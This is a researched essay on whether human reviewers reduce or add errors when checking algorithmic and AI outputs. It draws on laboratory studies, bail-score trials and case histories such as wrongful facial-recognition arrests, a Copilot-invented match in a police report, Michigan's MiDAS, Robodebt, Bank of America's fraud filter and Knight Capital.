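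Both sides can be right about the same tool. Suppose an agency's staff make 15 wrong decisions in every 1,000, while a cheaper program makes 40. The agency expects reviewers to catch 90% of the program's errors, which would leave 4, so it buys the program. The reviewers actually catch 30%, which leaves 28. They still prevent 12 errors, so removing them would make things worse. But the agency bought the program only because it trusted the review, and it now makes nearly twice as many errors as before.

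An agency should therefore not count untested review as a reason to adopt a tool. But once a tool is in use, lack of proof that review works is a poor reason to remove the reviewers, especially where a mistake could put someone in jail. If reviewers of loan refusals fail a fair test, the lender might protect applicants better by spending the money on audits and faster appeals. When a reviewer misses an error, Green would still hold the reviewer partly responsible, but would first ask whether the agency should have been using the tool and whether anyone could reasonably have been expected to catch the mistake.

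## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Reviewers can add mistakes as well as remove them. An analyst who unlocks a wrongly frozen account may also unlock one that belongs to a thief. Suppose a machine gets a share e of its cases wrong. A reviewer catches a share c of those errors but also wrongly reverses a share f of the correct outputs. If a decision has only two possible results, such as freezing an account or leaving it open, review reduces the number of errors only when

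e × c > (1 − e) × f

The left side is the share of all cases in which the reviewer corrects an error, and the right side is the share in which the reviewer introduces one.

Suppose a machine decides 10,000 cases and gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. A reviewer who catches half of these errors removes 100. If the same reviewer wrongly reverses 3% of the 9,800 correct outputs, that adds 294 errors, and the total rises from 200 to 394. Review would reduce the total only if the reviewer wrongly reversed less than about 1% of correct outputs. This limit falls as the machine becomes more accurate, so a reviewer who reduces errors with one machine can increase them with a better one. If the machine were wrong in only 0.2% of cases, the limit would be about 0.1%.

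Put more simply, the condition is that more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right. In the example, 100 were right and 294 were wrong. An organization can check whether it meets this condition by investigating its overrides, even if it doesn't know the machine's error rate.

Some mistakes do more harm than others, though. If leaving an innocent customer's account frozen were three times as harmful as unlocking a thief's, the 100 good overrides would count as 300 against the 294 bad ones, and the review would do slightly more good than harm.

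### Laboratory experiments

In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, those who saw an algorithm's recommendation made better predictions than those who didn't, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone, so their changes to its predictions did more harm than good. Seeing the recommendation reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race.

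A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and co-authors pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce accuracy on decisions and improve quality when creating content. The combination beat both when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person typically made the results worse than the AI's own. This supports Green's objection to relying on staff to check software that outperforms them.

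The average loss disappeared when the meta-analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. The comparison is also demanding, since people and AI together can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than people without AI.

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with GPT-4. In one, 192 people recruited online answered two-option questions that required specialist knowledge. The model got 75% of the questions right, and participants knew that it was usually but not always correct. They estimated the probability of each answer before and after chatting with it. Half of them first read arguments the model had written for both answers. Reading both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong but not more accurate overall, presumably because it also led some of them away from correct answers. When a machine is right three times out of four, review improves accuracy only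 if the share of wrong answers that reviewers correct is more than three times the share of right answers they reverse.

In the other experiment, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and could check them online. They became more confident in the answers after this research, even when the answers were wrong. This fits confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. Some participants also received guidance from the model on how to check its claims, but it gave them no overall advantage.

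In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, people and a model together did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed its data and concluded that much of the gain probably came from people who already had knowledge the model lacked. Such gains shrink as models learn more, although a reviewer can still add facts that aren't in the file.

Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but their arguments for wrong answers may be more persuasive. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which AI models argued for assigned answers, half of which were wrong. People agreed more often with the stronger models and were less accurate as a result.

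### Police officers and AI-drafted reports

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked experienced officers to correct prewritten police reports that contained invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. The project's organizer wrote in a Federation of American Scientists memo that officers missed many of these problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife when police encountered him. The memo doesn't include the share of problems they caught. The officers had no training in editing AI text and were taking part in a university exercise, so they might do better at work.

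In a separate experiment, Adams et al. tested supervisors. Across 354 ratings, the 92 senior officers who couldn't tell which reports Draft One had helped write said they would approve only about 22% of them, so they were not rubber-stamping. But although they rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate and less complete, they approved them at the same rate as the others.

The ACLU quotes an estimate by Ian Adams, a co-author and former police officer, that AI assistance lowered a typical report from about the 50th percentile for perceived accuracy to the 36th. The statistical evidence for this drop is modest (p = 0.038), and the ratings measure how accurate a report seemed to a supervisor, which may differ from how accurate it was. Sending back a sound report is at least less harmful than reversing a sound decision, because it mainly takes up an officer's time.

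An officer who checks a draft also relies on memory, which the draft can change. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated report of the incident, and some were given a version with false details. The false details impaired these participants' memory of the incident and influenced how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

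Two safeguards, actively looking for errors and watching body-camera footage, largely reduced these effects. But the researchers' conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), describes the protection as partial. The participants had only read about the incident, and an officer who was there might remember it better.

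### Judges who see a risk score

The best field evidence comes from courts. The Dane County trial in Wisconsin, which also provided the comparison of judge and machine on bail, tested whether seeing a risk score improved the judge's decisions. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a court employee numbered cases as they arrived, which made it essentially random whether the judge received the score. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the score's recommendation.

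Randomization avoids part of the selective-labels problem. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group and the judge releases 750 of each. Without the score, 130 of those released miss court; with it, 120 do. Because the two groups are alike, about the same number of people in each would miss court if released. With the score, the judge must therefore have set bail for ten more people who would have missed court and ten fewer who would have appeared. The judge made 20 fewer mistakes with the score, even though nobody knows what each person given bail would have done.

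In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score made the judge agree with its recommendations more often but didn't change the judge's error rate. The judge also didn't reliably override the score in the right cases.

A larger trial covers four Utah counties. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analyzed 9,855 first arrests there, using the same kind of score. This table compares the judges' decisions with the score's recommendations, whether or not the judges saw them:

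| Trial | Judge saw the score | Same as the score | More lenient | Harsher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | No | 69.9% | 20.7% | 9.4% |
| Dane County | Yes | 75.5% | 17.1% | 7.4% |
| Utah | No | 42.3% | 5.0% | 52.7% |
| Utah | Yes | 48.3% | 5.6% | 46.1% |

In both trials, showing the score raised agreement by about six percentage points. Utah judges who saw the score still overrode most recommendations to release, setting cash bail in about 72% of those cases.

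These judges worked from online files without a hearing. They had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and whatever criminal history they looked up, so their task was closer to a bank analyst's than most judges' work is. Some of their harshness may have had a basis. Among people who would have been released under the score, but whose judges didn't see it, police arrested or cited 14.0% of those given cash bail and 9.8% of those released without cash bail within two years. But 86% of the bail group had no new arrest or citation in that time, although some spent part of it in jail.

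Whether the Utah judges did better with the score depends on how much harm one thinks bail does. Imai and colleagues found that the case for showing judges the score grew stronger as they gave more weight to that harm, because the score made judges more lenient. They also point out that an ordinary risk score doesn't show whether bail would change anything. Some people would commit a crime either way, and for others bail might make crime more likely. An override can therefore be sensible even when the score is accurate. Similarly, a bank analyst might reasonably decline to freeze an account that a thief has already emptied.

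Researchers have also studied why people override a machine's recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia, where a score recommends which low-risk offenders could avoid prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges' departures from the score's recommendations varied with a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more leniency, while Black defendants received longer sentences. The score's influence also shrank over time, whereas growing automation bias would have increased it.

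Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared 62 judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's recommendations and found that some judges did better than the algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address is a weak predictor of whether someone will miss court or reoffend. This suggests that letting judges override the algorithm can help or do harm, depending on the judge.

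### Why the findings clash

Many laboratory participants defer to a machine even when it is wrong, while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign of over-reliance among judges, and many overrides. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. In the GPT-4 experiments, researchers knew the right answer and could see what people did when the model was wrong. Researchers studying courts can easily count disagreements, but it is much harder for them to show which ones were mistakes. A judge who overrides half of a score's recommendations is not showing automation bias in the ordinary sense, but may still be overriding the recommendations that were correct.

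How much reviewers know also affects how readily they accept a machine's answer. People facing specialist questions outside their field know too little to challenge a confident answer. A judge who has handled thousands of bail cases already has habits and opinions, and a six-point score gives the judge no reason to change them. Laboratory participants can also resist advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment in which people changed their predictions about defendants in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

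If this explanation is right, reviewers of AI agents could make either mistake. A bank analyst who knows nothing about the roofer and reads a well-written case for freezing his account is in much the same position as the people checking GPT-4's answers. A detective who already has a suspect in mind is more like the judges, and may dismiss a correct warning that the evidence is weak. The court evidence is mostly about simple scores used in the United States, so it offers limited reassurance about general-purpose models that generate arguments for their conclusions.

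### Judging before looking

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the machine's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), which is about software security, argues that someone who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer an independent check on it. The memory experiment on police reports gives some support for asking officers to write down what they remember before they open the AI's draft.

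Recording a judgment first takes about as long as doing the work without the machine, so reviewers would lose much of the time an agent saves. People may also stick to what they have written down, which would protect them from the machine's errors but make them slower to accept its corrections, so c and f may rise together. There is little direct evidence that recording a judgment first improves final decisions.

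If analysts record a decision before they see the machine's output and again afterward, the bank can compare the two. If the first decision was right and the final one was wrong, the machine probably misled the analyst. If the first was wrong and the final one was right, the machine helped. A bank that records only the final decision can't tell these cases apart.

A cheaper version is to have the reviewer read the case against the machine's answer, as in the GPT-4 experiment with arguments for both sides. A bank's agent could give its reasons for freezing an account along with the best innocent explanation for the suspicious payment. Judging by that experiment, analysts would catch more wrongful freezes, but the bank would need to track how many thieves' accounts they unlocked.

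### Planted errors

Planted errors, such as the nonsense details Draft One can insert into reports, test whether officers read what they approve. Police departments choose whether to switch this feature on, and ACLU (2024) quotes Axon's chief executive as admitting, "We're generally getting not-great feedback." An officer who deletes a sentence about a flying squirrel has shown only that he read it. To notice that the draft says the wrong person held a knife, he would have to compare it with his memory or the video.

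According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, officers who keep missing realistic planted errors may need training if there are only a few of them, but if there are many, the department has a wider problem. The department would also need a reliable way to remove every planted error before a report became official, which matters much more for a false mention of a knife than for an obvious error such as a squirrel.

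A small test gives only a rough estimate of one person's catch rate. An officer who finds 10 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 27% to 73%. Planted errors also measure only c, so an analyst who rejected everything would get a perfect score. To measure f, a bank has to mix in cases that it knows the agent got right and count how many the analyst reverses.

Ghanem's paper also shows why analysts who score well on planted errors may do worse on real ones. Suppose a bank has 10,000 cases, half easy and half hard. The agent errs in 1% of the easy cases and 3% of the hard ones, which makes 50 errors in easy cases and 150 in hard ones. Analysts miss 20% of errors in easy cases and 80% in hard ones. If the bank plants errors evenly across both groups, analysts will miss 50% of them, which suggests that 100 of the agent's 200 errors will get through. But because most of the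 agent's errors are in hard cases, analysts will miss 130 of them, 10 in easy cases and 120 in hard ones.

In general, if b is the agent's chance of an error on a given case and t is the reviewer's chance of missing that error, then

share of cases with an uncaught error = average b × average t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the agent and the reviewer struggle with the same cases. Here the first term is 1% and the covariance is 0.3%, for a total of 1.3%. Ghanem proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the machine's own errors by their miss rate on independently planted errors. Here that is 65% divided by 50%, or 1.3. A ratio above 1 means that the planted test makes the reviewer look better than they are.

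### Enough time to find something out

Reviewers with only seconds per case can struggle to check every one. In workshops, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and look for mistakes there, or to concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops were about how people experienced the task, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors.

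Faas and colleagues also cite a theory that effective overseers need knowledge, power, self-control and the motivation to do the job properly. A tired or bored reviewer may have all the relevant records and the authority to unlock an account, and still not look closely. Recchia and colleagues cite a review that found automation bias gets worse when people have more to keep in mind, which is another reason to limit the number of cases.

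But more time doesn't guarantee better review. The people who researched GPT-4's answers online had time to check them, and they still became more confident in wrong ones. Extra time probably helps most when reviewers spend it on evidence that the machine didn't use or select. An officer can watch the video, and a bank analyst might make a phone call, although the call could warn a real launderer.

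An organization could also show recommendations only when they are likely to help. Using the Dane County data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the best such rule would show the judge the score only for defendants with many risk factors. That rule would have cut the error rate for predicting new crime by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the score.

### Counting overrides

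Many organizations could track how often reviewers override the machine, but the rate alone can mislead. If an agent is wrong in 2% of cases, an analyst who overrides 2% of its decisions may look perfectly calibrated without reducing the number of errors. In 10,000 cases, if half of the 200 overrides are wrong, the analyst corrects 100 errors and adds 100 new ones. An override rate well above the known error rate, as in the opening example, is a clearer warning, because some of the overrides must be wrong.

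Auditors therefore need to check both individual overrides and a sample of approved cases against the facts. A bank could then give more authority to analysts whose overrides are usually right, although it would need enough overrides from each analyst to distinguish skill from luck.

Police departments often lack the records needed to tell whether officers catch the AI's mistakes. EFF says that Axon's Draft One keeps no record of which parts of a report the AI wrote and which the officer added, so outsiders can't count corrections. Axon (2025) describes an analysis that compares drafts with the reports officers submit, after software removes personal information, to help improve the drafts. This could show how much officers edit, but an officer who corrects the punctuation may still leave in a false accusation.

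The Boulder Police Department acknowledges that AI drafts can contain mistakes and says that an officer reviews and approves every report. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, the department also tried a monthly audit that compared AI-generated reports with video, which is a much better test than counting officers' signatures. Oklahoma City police tried comparing AI reports with ones officers had written.

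### A trial for agents

None of these studies tested bank analysts reviewing an agent that can freeze an account, or detectives reviewing one that has assembled a case against a suspect. A large bank could run the first of these tests by randomly assigning analysts to three groups. One group would see the agent's recommendation and reasons immediately, the second would record a decision before seeing them, and the third would see the recommendation and have time to look up other records and question the customer. The bank would log what the agent proposed in every case.

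Investigators who didn't know which answer came from the agent would then work out the truth in each case where the analyst overrode it. They could skip the other cases, because review changes nothing when the analyst agrees with the agent. For each group, the benefit of review per 1,000 cases is the number of right overrides minus the number of wrong ones. If 60% of a group's overrides were right, a sample of about 200 overrides would usually be enough to show that the true share was above half. Collecting that many would take about 5,000 cases at the override rate in the opening example.

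The trial should include many analysts and run for months, so that habits such as deference have time to form. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that the Dane County analysis covers only one judge, and simulates what might happen with several. A bank should also include some analysts who work without the agent, to find out whether the new arrangement works better than the old one.

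Some cases would stay unresolved, so the researchers could report the result twice, counting every unresolved override first as right and then as wrong. If review came out ahead both times, the unresolved cases wouldn't change the conclusion.

Police could start by testing detectives on closed cases in which later evidence, such as DNA or a confirmed alibi, showed who was responsible. An AI agent would assemble each file using only what was known at the time, and detectives from another department would decide whether it justified an arrest. Some of the files should point to the wrong person, and some should leave out a fact that a detective could discover by asking. The test wouldn't put anyone at risk of arrest, though detectives might be more careful than usual if they knew they were being tested.

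Either organization would have to repeat its trial after a major update to the agent. If the new version made half as many errors and reviewers behaved exactly as before, they would correct half as many mistakes and wrongly reverse slightly more correct outputs. If 60% of overrides were right before the update, only about 43% would be right afterward, and review would add more errors than it removed.

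## What happened where review was thin or missing

Few organizations have run trials like these, so most of the evidence about weak review comes from lawsuits, official inquiries and newspaper investigations. In some cases, the people who were supposed to check the machine's output didn't check it enough, and in others the organization had nobody checking it.

### Angela Lipps

A woman with a fake ID stole from several banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighboring West Fargo ran the ID photo through facial recognition software, which matched it with a social media photo of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. Lipps had never been to North Dakota, according to the lawsuit described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

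The software may have been right about whose face was on the card. But a thief can put anyone's photo on a fake ID, so the match was weak evidence of who had carried the card into the bank. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance photos of the thief, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). Lipps's lawsuit alleges that she and the woman in the footage differed in build, facial features and tattoos.

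A person was supposed to catch the error. Vagle notes that the software's manufacturer, which The Jerusalem Post identifies as Clearview AI, told reporters that "independent corroboration by trained law enforcement professionals is required". West Fargo's detectives had the same match and decided they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case, but a Fargo detective requested an arrest warrant.

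Police arrested Lipps on July 14, 2025, while she was babysitting. She spent about three months in a Tennessee jail and then more than two in Fargo, where she couldn't pay a $100,000 bond. She and her lawyer produced bank records showing she was in Tennessee during the thefts. Prosecutors dropped the charges on December 23, and she left jail the next day, 163 days after her arrest. The match may not explain all of her time in jail, because Tennessee was also resolving alleged probation violations from an unrelated case.

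Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, did not learn about the detectives' mistaken assumption until March 2026, almost three months after Lipps's release. That same week, the department had said it used the right safeguards.

By then Lipps had lost her home, her car and other belongings. Zibolski apologized for the damage to the community's trust. He did not apologize to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. Prosecutors had dropped the charges without prejudice, so they could bring them again. Zibolski temporarily banned his officers from using other departments' facial recognition, and his interim successor told A&E that the department had since adopted a formal policy. Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September. Fargo denies all her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss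 Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

A second bank-fraud case looks very similar. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail after a false facial recognition match in Maryland, according to *Facial Recognition AI Misidentifies Woman, Leading to Wrongful Six-Month Incarceration* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents.

### Arrests after a face match

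Detectives in other cities have also failed to corroborate a match, as Fargo's did. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) identified 75 American police departments that use facial recognition. Forty shared records of cases that led to arrests, and 23 of those gave enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. In 15 of those 23 departments, officers arrested people the software had matched, despite having no independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules.

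Police can arrest the right person without corroboration. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four such arrests. One suspect pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were pending when the Post published its findings. The 23 departments were the ones with detailed records, so other departments may be better or worse.

The Post found eight people whom police had wrongly arrested after a match. According to Fortune's (2025) summary of the findings, police failed to check alibis in six cases, failed to collect key evidence in five, ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three, and ignored contradictory evidence in two.

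Christopher Gatlin's case shows how a weak match can come to look strong. In December 2020, two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis. Months later, a detective used facial recognition software to compare a blurry image of one attacker, whose hood and surgical mask covered part of his face, with more than 250,000 mug shots. The software returned several people who looked similar, including Gatlin. If the attacker had never been arrested in the area, every name on the list would have been wrong.

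Police then put Gatlin's photo in a lineup for the guard, whose brain injury had left him with almost no memory of the attack. The guard first pointed to another man, and picked Gatlin only after a detective told him to imagine the men wearing hats. The psychologist Gary Wells told the Post that such a lineup proves little even when police run it properly, because the software has already searched for someone who looks like the attacker, and a witness is likely to pick that person whether or not he is guilty. The lineup therefore partly repeats the software's comparison, although it looks like separate evidence in court.

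The city's policy warned officers not to base any decision solely on a match, and the county police say they require a supervisor to review any case where a match helps lead to an arrest. Police still arrested Gatlin in August 2021, and he spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. His public defender obtained a body-camera video of the lineup, which prosecutors had not known about even though a police report mentioned it. A judge watched the video in February 2024 and immediately excluded the identification. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month, about 31 months after the arrest, and Gatlin sued in January 2025.

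In another of the eight cases, the facial recognition match was correct and would have counted as a success in a test of the software's accuracy. Miami police were investigating a fraudulent $36,000 check, and an investigator at Truist bank sent them the wrong surveillance clip. It showed Jason Vernau, who had cashed a legitimate $1,500 check at the same branch that day. The software identified him, and he spent three days in jail. His lawyer said the police never looked at his accounts or at the time of the transaction.

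Some of the others received compensation. In Woodbridge, New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to another man. The town settled his lawsuit for $300,000 about five years later. In another case, a trained examiner picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of possible matches and later described in detail how well his features fit. Detroit paid Williams the same amount and agreed to require officers to find independent evidence before seeking a warrant for someone the software has identified.

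By June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology. A list from the ACLU of Georgia includes arrests in Phoenix, New York and Orlando in 2024 and 2025.

### A football match that never happened

A general-purpose model's role is clearest in a case from Britain. In October 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group, a panel the city council convenes for large events, had to decide whether fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv could attend a match at Aston Villa on November 6. West Midlands Police recommended keeping them out, mainly because of disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam the year before. The group agreed on October 16.

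After public criticism, the group arranged to reconsider on October 24 and asked the police for a written report. The report described a match between Maccabi and West Ham in November 2023 that had never taken place, an error anyone could have found in minutes by looking up the two clubs' past fixtures. An interviewee from the force told the police inspectorate that the match came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, found that some of the report's contents had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing it. Yet the report had been approved at the most senior level of the force.

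The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because it first appeared eight days later. But in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), Parliament's Home Affairs Committee found that a police letter dated October 10, six days before the decision, already contained questionable claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search. The committee also found that the use of Copilot was unauthorized, which helps explain why nobody had a procedure for checking its output.

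Many of the report's mistakes did not come from AI. It gave the number of Dutch officers deployed in Amsterdam as 5,000. Dutch commanders told inspectors they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 only in connection with a match in Paris. The report also described Maccabi fans throwing people into a river, but the Dutch police knew of only one person in a canal, a Maccabi supporter. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the force's case. Officers who already expected trouble from these fans had little reason to question a search result that seemed to confirm their expectations.

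Copilot's role emerged slowly. Chief Constable Craig Guildford told the committee on December 1 that the West Ham match came from "social media scraping" and denied that AI was involved. On January 6 he blamed a Google search and said that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in a letter on January 12, 80 days after the group's October 24 meeting. His staff had not told him, so the committee accepted that he had not deliberately misled it, but it criticized his lack of curiosity.

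The fans had missed the match, and that could not be undone. The force's acting chief apologized to members of the local Jewish community, whom officers had failed to consult before the decision. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member. Guildford had already left the force.

### An app that outranks a birth certificate

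In Fargo and Birmingham, officers skipped a check they should have made. Officials at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) have reportedly gone further and told lawmakers that officers may disregard evidence that contradicts a facial recognition app. ICE officers use the app, Mobile Fortify, on their phones to scan people's faces and look up their identity and immigration status. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had described an apparent match as "definitive". According to Common Dreams, he added that an officer could ignore a birth certificate showing American citizenship if the app identified the person as a foreigner.

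This seems to conflict with the policy of ICE's parent department. Civil liberties groups led by EPIC (2025) quote the most recent known version in a letter opposing the app. It bars officers from using facial recognition as the "sole basis" for law enforcement action, so they have to look for other evidence, which the officials' account would let them ignore.

The app has made at least one serious error. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* draws on testimony from an official at Customs and Border Protection, ICE's sister agency. During a 2025 immigration raid in Oregon, officers scanned a detained woman's face, and the app returned two different names, both wrong. Even an officer who knew nothing about her could have seen that the two names couldn't both be definitive. But if the app had returned the same wrong name twice, the officer might have taken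 the repetition as confirmation.

There is no public count of wrong matches or of people detained because of them. Thompson was relaying what officials told him, which doesn't show how often officers reject documents. ICE gives people no opportunity to decline a scan and keeps the photos for 15 years, even when they match nobody, according to a government privacy document reproduced by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. ICE also plans to give local police an app that Biometric Update believes is the same one.

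### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's MiDAS system, which accused people of unemployment fraud, allows a rare comparison between decisions made with and without a person involved. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it looked for differences between what people had told the state and what employers had reported. One method spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly across the 13 weeks of the quarter. A worker might earn $5,200 in the first four weeks, lose the job and honestly claim benefits for the other nine. The software would assign $400 of pay to every week, including the nine without work, so the claim would look fraudulent.

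The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. Anyone who failed to answer within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud, with a penalty of four times the disputed benefits plus interest.

The 93% error rate that critics often cite comes from the state's review of an early batch of 22,427 automated findings. Its fuller review, which it finished in 2017, gives a better comparison:

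| How the state made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

It is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to human review. Suppose the two groups had started out alike, with 85 false accusations and 15 true ones in every 100. If staff kept all 15 true accusations, they would have had to reject about 73 of the 85 false ones to bring the error rate down to 44%. It seems unlikely that staff at an agency that made so many false accusations would have caught 86% of them. More likely, the cases that reached staff were different to begin with. "Some human involvement" may also have meant much less than a full review.

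The 44% is therefore more informative than the gap. Even where a person took part, the state wrongly accused almost 10,000 people or households of fraud, counting each finding once. A rule requiring a person to handle every case would not have fixed the formula or the unread questionnaires.

Workers and their lawyers sued in federal court in April 2015, and the state stopped issuing fully automated findings that summer, almost two years after they began. It refunded about $21 million. A separate class action ended in a $20 million settlement in 2022, nine years after the system started. Refunds repaired only part of the harm to people who had gone bankrupt or lost their homes in the meantime.

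### Australia's Robodebt

Australia made nearly the same mistake on a larger scale. From 2016, its Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with their annual tax records, spreading the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights. Previously, when the figures disagreed, staff had contacted employers for pay records. The new scheme left recipients to find old payslips and disprove the debt, which let the government go from about 20,000 cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

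The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it conceded in a court case that this was unlawful. By then it had raised invalid debts of about A$1.76 billion against roughly 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of that. It repaid the money, and agreed to A$112 million in compensation in 2020 and another A$475 million in 2025. A royal commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the government had gone ahead with the scheme even though officials had been warned about its legality.

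### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid out unemployment benefits for several states on prepaid debit cards. Criminals stole from many of these cards, and the bank was supposed to investigate each cardholder's report of missing money. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, in the fall of 2020 the bank replaced reasonable investigations with an automated filter. If a report triggered one of a few simple flags, the bank rejected it and froze the account.

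The filter flagged some victims of theft, who had just lost their jobs, as thieves. The bank even applied it to old claims that its staff had already investigated and paid. Cardholders who called to object could wait for hours, and the bank often sent them to state agencies that couldn't unlock their cards. They had a formal right of appeal but couldn't reach anyone who could act on it.

Cardholders sued in January 2021, within months of the change, and the bank kept using the filter until about mid-2021. In July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million and the OCC fined it $125 million. The regulators also ordered it to compensate customers, which the CFPB expected to cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The bank settled without admitting wrongdoing and pointed out that the expansion of benefits had led to unprecedented fraud.

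That defense is partly reasonable, since a bank facing thousands of false claims can't take its time investigating each one. But customers bore most of the harm from the filter, so the bank could save money on investigations while wrongful freezes accumulated.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's loss in 2012 shows what happens when software trades too fast for people to review its orders. Knight, one of the largest traders of American stocks, began using new software on August 1. A technician had copied it to only seven of the firm's eight servers. When the market opened, the eighth server ran code that Knight had stopped using years before. That code kept sending orders without registering that they had already been filled.

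According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, Knight was trying to fill 212 customer orders. But its system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, involving 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million.

Knight's staff were present throughout. Before trading began, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts, and they generally went unread. Once the losses began, employees looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run the old code too.

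The trades were too fast for a person to approve each one, but an automatic limit could have worked. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the trading. The firm survived only because investors put in $400 million within days, and it paid a $12 million penalty in 2013.

### AI agents in 2026

There appears to be no well-documented public case from 2026 in which an AI agent acting alone caused a loss at a financial firm or led police to act against the wrong person. The insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents. Copilot supplied false information, but officers chose to use it.

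The lack of a known case is less reassuring than it sounds. Few police forces let software act without an officer, so agents have had few chances to cause a wrongful arrest. Banks use more agents, but outsiders would seldom hear about a failure. If an agent wrongly froze 300 accounts and the bank unlocked them the next day, customers would know only that their cards had stopped working. The bank might call it a technical problem, and customers couldn't tell whether an agent, an older fraud score or an employee had caused it. Large losses are harder to hide, so the lack of a known case is better evidence against an agent disaster on Knight's scale than against many small errors.

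### Who finds the error

These cases involve very different technology, but in most of them ordinary evidence that already existed exposed the mistake. They differed in who looked for that evidence and how soon.

| Case | Evidence that exposed the error | Who pressed the issue | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipps | Bank records | Lipps and her lawyer | 5 months from arrest to dismissal |
| Gatlin | Video of the lineup | His public defender | 31 months from arrest to dismissal |
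| West Midlands Police | Fixture lists and Dutch reports | Journalists, MPs and inspectors | 80 days from the October 24 meeting to the admission about Copilot |
| MiDAS | Workers' weekly pay | Workers and their lawyers | 22 months until fully automated findings stopped |
| Bank of America | Details of the disputed transactions | Cardholders and regulators | Less than a year until the bank dropped the filter |
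| Robodebt | Payslips | Recipients and their lawyers | More than 3 years until averaging alone stopped |
| Knight Capital | The firm's own trades | Its staff | 45 minutes |

Knight found its problem fastest, and it was the only organization in the table that was losing its own money by the minute. In the other cases, the error mainly harmed outsiders, who had to prove the mistake to an institution with little reason to hurry. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, and a runaway trading system would be easy to notice in any firm. Still, the difference fits the argument that banks will take more care over payments than over freezes.

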